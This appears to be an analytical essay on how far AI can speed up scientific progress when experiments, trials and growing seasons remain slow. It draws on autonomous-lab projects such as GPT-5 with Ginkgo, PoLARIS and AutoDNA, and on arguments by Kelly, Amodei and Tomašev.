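Kelly expected AI to speed up science and objected only to the idea that it would do so instantly. AlphaFold has since achieved a version of the first step he mocked, although it was trained on data from decades of laboratory work. He also wrote that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a collider. That goes too far, because Le Verrier found Neptune by calculating from other people's observations.

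*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but lists four ways to get results sooner: speed up each experiment, use less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. A reduction that large is realistic for some problems, such as finding the temperature at which a plastic turns brittle, but choosing doses well in a noisy drug trial reduces the number of patients needed by only about a quarter.

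In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller account of what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. He names the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, rules made by people, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to get around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace tests on live animals. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which is roughly a tenfold speed-up and far short of the scenario Kelly attacked.

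### Ten years, three of them spent thinking

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. The same arithmetic applies to research. If experiments take up a share s of a project's time, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Suppose a project takes ten years, seven of them spent on experiments, so that s = 0.7. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 years. If thinking takes no time, the project still takes seven years, which is only 1.43 times faster.

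This calculation treats the seven years as fixed, but better thinking can shorten them too. Each row of the table adds one improvement to those in the row above.

| Improvement | Years of thinking | Years of experiments | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Better choices halve the number of tests | 0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Two tests run at once | 0 | 1.75 | 5.7 |
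| Each test takes half as long | 0 | 0.875 | 11.4 |

Three modest improvements to the experiments therefore help far more than unlimited thinking speed on its own. If two of the seven years are a follow-up period that nobody can shorten, the same improvements make the project only 3.8 times as fast, and no improvement to the rest could make it more than five times as fast.

A field's progress depends on how many projects succeed as well as on how long each one takes. If 10% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, each approved drug requires ten sets of trials on average. If better predictions raised that to 50%, each would need only two. Patients would get five times as many new drugs from the same number of trials, although no single drug would arrive any sooner. Genetic evidence about a drug's target already raises the success rate somewhat.

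### What autonomous laboratories have done

A chemist working by hand rarely runs more than about ten organic reactions a day, according to *Infrastructure First* (2026), while the robot scientist Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day. Several newer systems also let software decide what to test next.

The largest published example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using OpenAI's GPT-5 model to look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes the DNA for a protein with the contents of burst bacteria, salts, a source of energy and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so the robots could measure how much each mixture made.

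GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, analyzed the results and designed the next batch. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and bought new ones GPT-5 had suggested. After six rounds and 29,527 mixtures, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the $698 another team had reported.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5. Before the fourth round, the staff improved the bacterial extract, switched to a different DNA design, and gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the other team's paper. Results then jumped, but nobody can separate the effects of changes made at the same time. GPT-5 deserves credit for proposing several of the other team's key ingredients before it had seen the paper. But one of the best recipes made clearly visible amounts of only six of twelve other proteins. The work had not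 yet gone through peer review in June 2026, according to WKNO's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

In each round, the mixtures usually had to sit for 20 hours, while GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse the data and propose new tests (Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*). If GPT-5 had done this instantly, each 21-hour cycle would have been only about 5% shorter. Six such cycles take little more than five days, but the project took six months, so most of that time must have gone on other things, such as working through hundreds of plates, improving the chemicals and waiting for busy machines. More robots and better organisation could speed up much of this.

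The project also shows that smaller experiments, which *Think Twice* recommends, can rank candidates wrongly even when they are quick and cheap. The recipe that was cheapest in small tubes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre there, but only 0.29 in the much smaller wells that the robots used for screening, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Of the six finalists, it made the least protein in those wells.

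PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, gets results much sooner than the experiments on protein mixtures. Its researchers chose the starting chemicals and set the goal of making lead-free crystal sheets, billionths of a metre thick, that glow as brightly as possible. The machine chose the amounts, temperature and reaction time, made each recipe in a tiny flowing droplet, measured the light and adjusted the next recipe. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and found what NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* calls the best material of its kind. If each droplet had needed 20 hours, as the protein mixtures did, running 120 experiments one after another would have taken 100 days.

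In a study of yeast under stress at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, software searched about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology and combined the results with laboratory measurements. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them* reports that this produced 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. The researchers selected hypotheses about five of these amino acids to test. A language model helped design the tests, robots did most of the work, and people moved samples between machines and restocked supplies.

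The system predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment did not support this. Measurements from the failed test pointed to another compound, aminoadipate. When the team tested it, growth improved by about 7% for each additional millimole per litre. In another case, the system proposed that proline would protect yeast from the acid, then found in its database that an earlier experiment had already contradicted this, which saved the team a test.

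AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, may be the most independent of these systems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and *Nature* published the work in November 2026. A person types a request, and AI agents search the literature, choose reagents, plan the procedure and write the code for more than 20 types of instrument. People restock and maintain the machines. In one run of 11,382 machine operations, AutoDNA wrote digital data into DNA and read it back without errors (中村, 2026, *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*).

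It also matched experts' yields in making DNA with enzymes and identified a known cancer mutation, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). The execution is impressive, but none of these results answered an open scientific question.

Counting experiments can give a misleading picture of progress. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, recommend counting actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because a laboratory can perform more actions without confirming more claims. For example, the A-Lab's robots worked quickly, but critics found no new materials among its products.

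The protein and crystal projects also had goals that a machine could measure quickly and procedures that they could repeat many times. Much laboratory work is different. Ashu Singhal, whose company Benchling sells software to laboratories, told R&D World that many tests are one-off jobs that may never repay the cost of automating them. In a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, an industry body, only 1% of life scientists said AI was proving valuable in the wet laboratory, where people handle chemicals and living material.

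### Mice, patients and growing seasons

Robots cannot make a mouse age faster. Laboratory mice typically live for two or three years, so testing from birth whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. In 2009, David Harrison and colleagues reported that the drug rapamycin extended the lives of mice that were already 600 days old when they first received it. A laboratory that keeps a stock of old mice could therefore skip the first 20 months of such a test, but it would still have to wait for the mice to die. The same test in people would take decades.

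Researchers running human trials have to find volunteers as well as wait for results. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could make recruitment harder by designing treatments for ever smaller groups of patients. Suppose half of patients recover from a disease without treatment, and 2,000 a year volunteer for trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises recovery to 55%, a trial needs about 3,100 patients, which takes 19 months to recruit. If the drug suits only the 5% of patients with a particular mutation, there are 100 suitable volunteers a year, and recruitment takes 31 years.

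But a well-targeted drug may work much better. If it raised recovery to 90%, the trial would need only about 40 patients and could recruit them in five months. Amodei argues in his essay that many trials are slow because the drugs in them barely work. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs would shorten recruitment without changing any rules.

AI could not speed up patient follow-up in the same way. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however good the drug is. Doctors can sometimes use an earlier sign instead, such as a change in the blood, but they need to know that it predicts the outcomes patients care about. A rise in "good" cholesterol looked like such a sign until torcetrapib, a drug that raised it, failed. Checking whether an early sign is reliable usually takes long trials too, though later drugs can then benefit from that work.

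Tomašev and colleagues give other examples. A plant breeder who wants a crop that survives drought has to wait for growing seasons in several climates. Doctors may randomise patients only when experts are genuinely unsure which treatment is better, so they can't run trials as freely as a software company tests two versions of a web page. And the cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years, even as computers and screening methods improved enormously. Faster early research therefore may not make the whole process faster.

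### When the test is itself a computation

In mathematics, s is close to zero because a proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without touching the physical world. This is true of theoretical physics, but testing a prediction about a new particle may still require a collider.

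The most striking example is the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, and Tomašev and colleagues treat the problem as solved. The institute's rules require publication, then a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it cannot award the prize before late 2028.

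Even in mathematics, checking a result can take longer than finding it. Lean can speed up the checking, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Computing power can also be a limit. Tomašev and colleagues note that the Navier–Stokes result required a large, expensive deployment of AI agents. And a proof about the equations cannot show how closely real water follows them.

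A programmer can test in seconds whether a new algorithm sorts a list correctly or runs faster than the old one. But to find out whether people work better with a new program, she has to give it to some people and wait.

### Can enough data make up for slow experiments?

Tomašev and colleagues argue that stored data cannot replace physical tests, but they want AI systems to use all the data available. They propose discarding weak ideas using existing data and simulations, testing the rest in small experiments, and saving expensive experiments for the few that remain. This would reduce the number of slow tests, but some would still be needed.

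The journalist Reed Albergotti is more optimistic. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (2026), he predicts that drugs will come from patterns in enormous datasets instead of from scientists' understanding of the body. He borrows the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that AI had advanced most when researchers stopped building in their own knowledge and relied on computing power. Albergotti expects robots to work around the clock, "industrializing trial-and-error experimentation" until breakthroughs come.

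The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Albergotti thinks biology can do without elegant hypotheses, but the robots he envisions would run more experiments than ever. The virtual cell contests give his view some support, since varied screening data seemed to help more than more sophisticated models did. But some of the data he has in mind, such as measurements of thousands of proteins in people's blood, are observational, so collecting more of them generally would not show which proteins cause disease. Robots also would not speed up the testing of a drug whose effects take ten years to appear.

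### A system with no laboratory of its own

GPT-5 cannot handle laboratory equipment, so it sent Ginkgo a file describing each plate of mixtures and received a file of results. Outside researchers have been able to order runs from Ginkgo since March 2026, starting at $39, and contract laboratories have long carried out tests for drug companies. An AI system that is denied direct control of a laboratory can therefore still get experiments done, provided that someone will run them.

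Human review might not slow the system down much. If a person had taken a week to review each of GPT-5's six rounds, the project would have taken seven and a half months instead of six. But in a fast laboratory like PoLARIS, waiting a week before each of the 120 experiments would extend the work from 12 hours to more than two years.

If nobody will run its tests, the system can still use existing experimental results. It could learn from the Chalmers database that proline does not protect yeast from formic acid, because somebody had already measured this. It could also guess that aminoadipate does protect yeast, but it probably could not have looked this up before the researchers' experiment, because they believe they were the first to show it.
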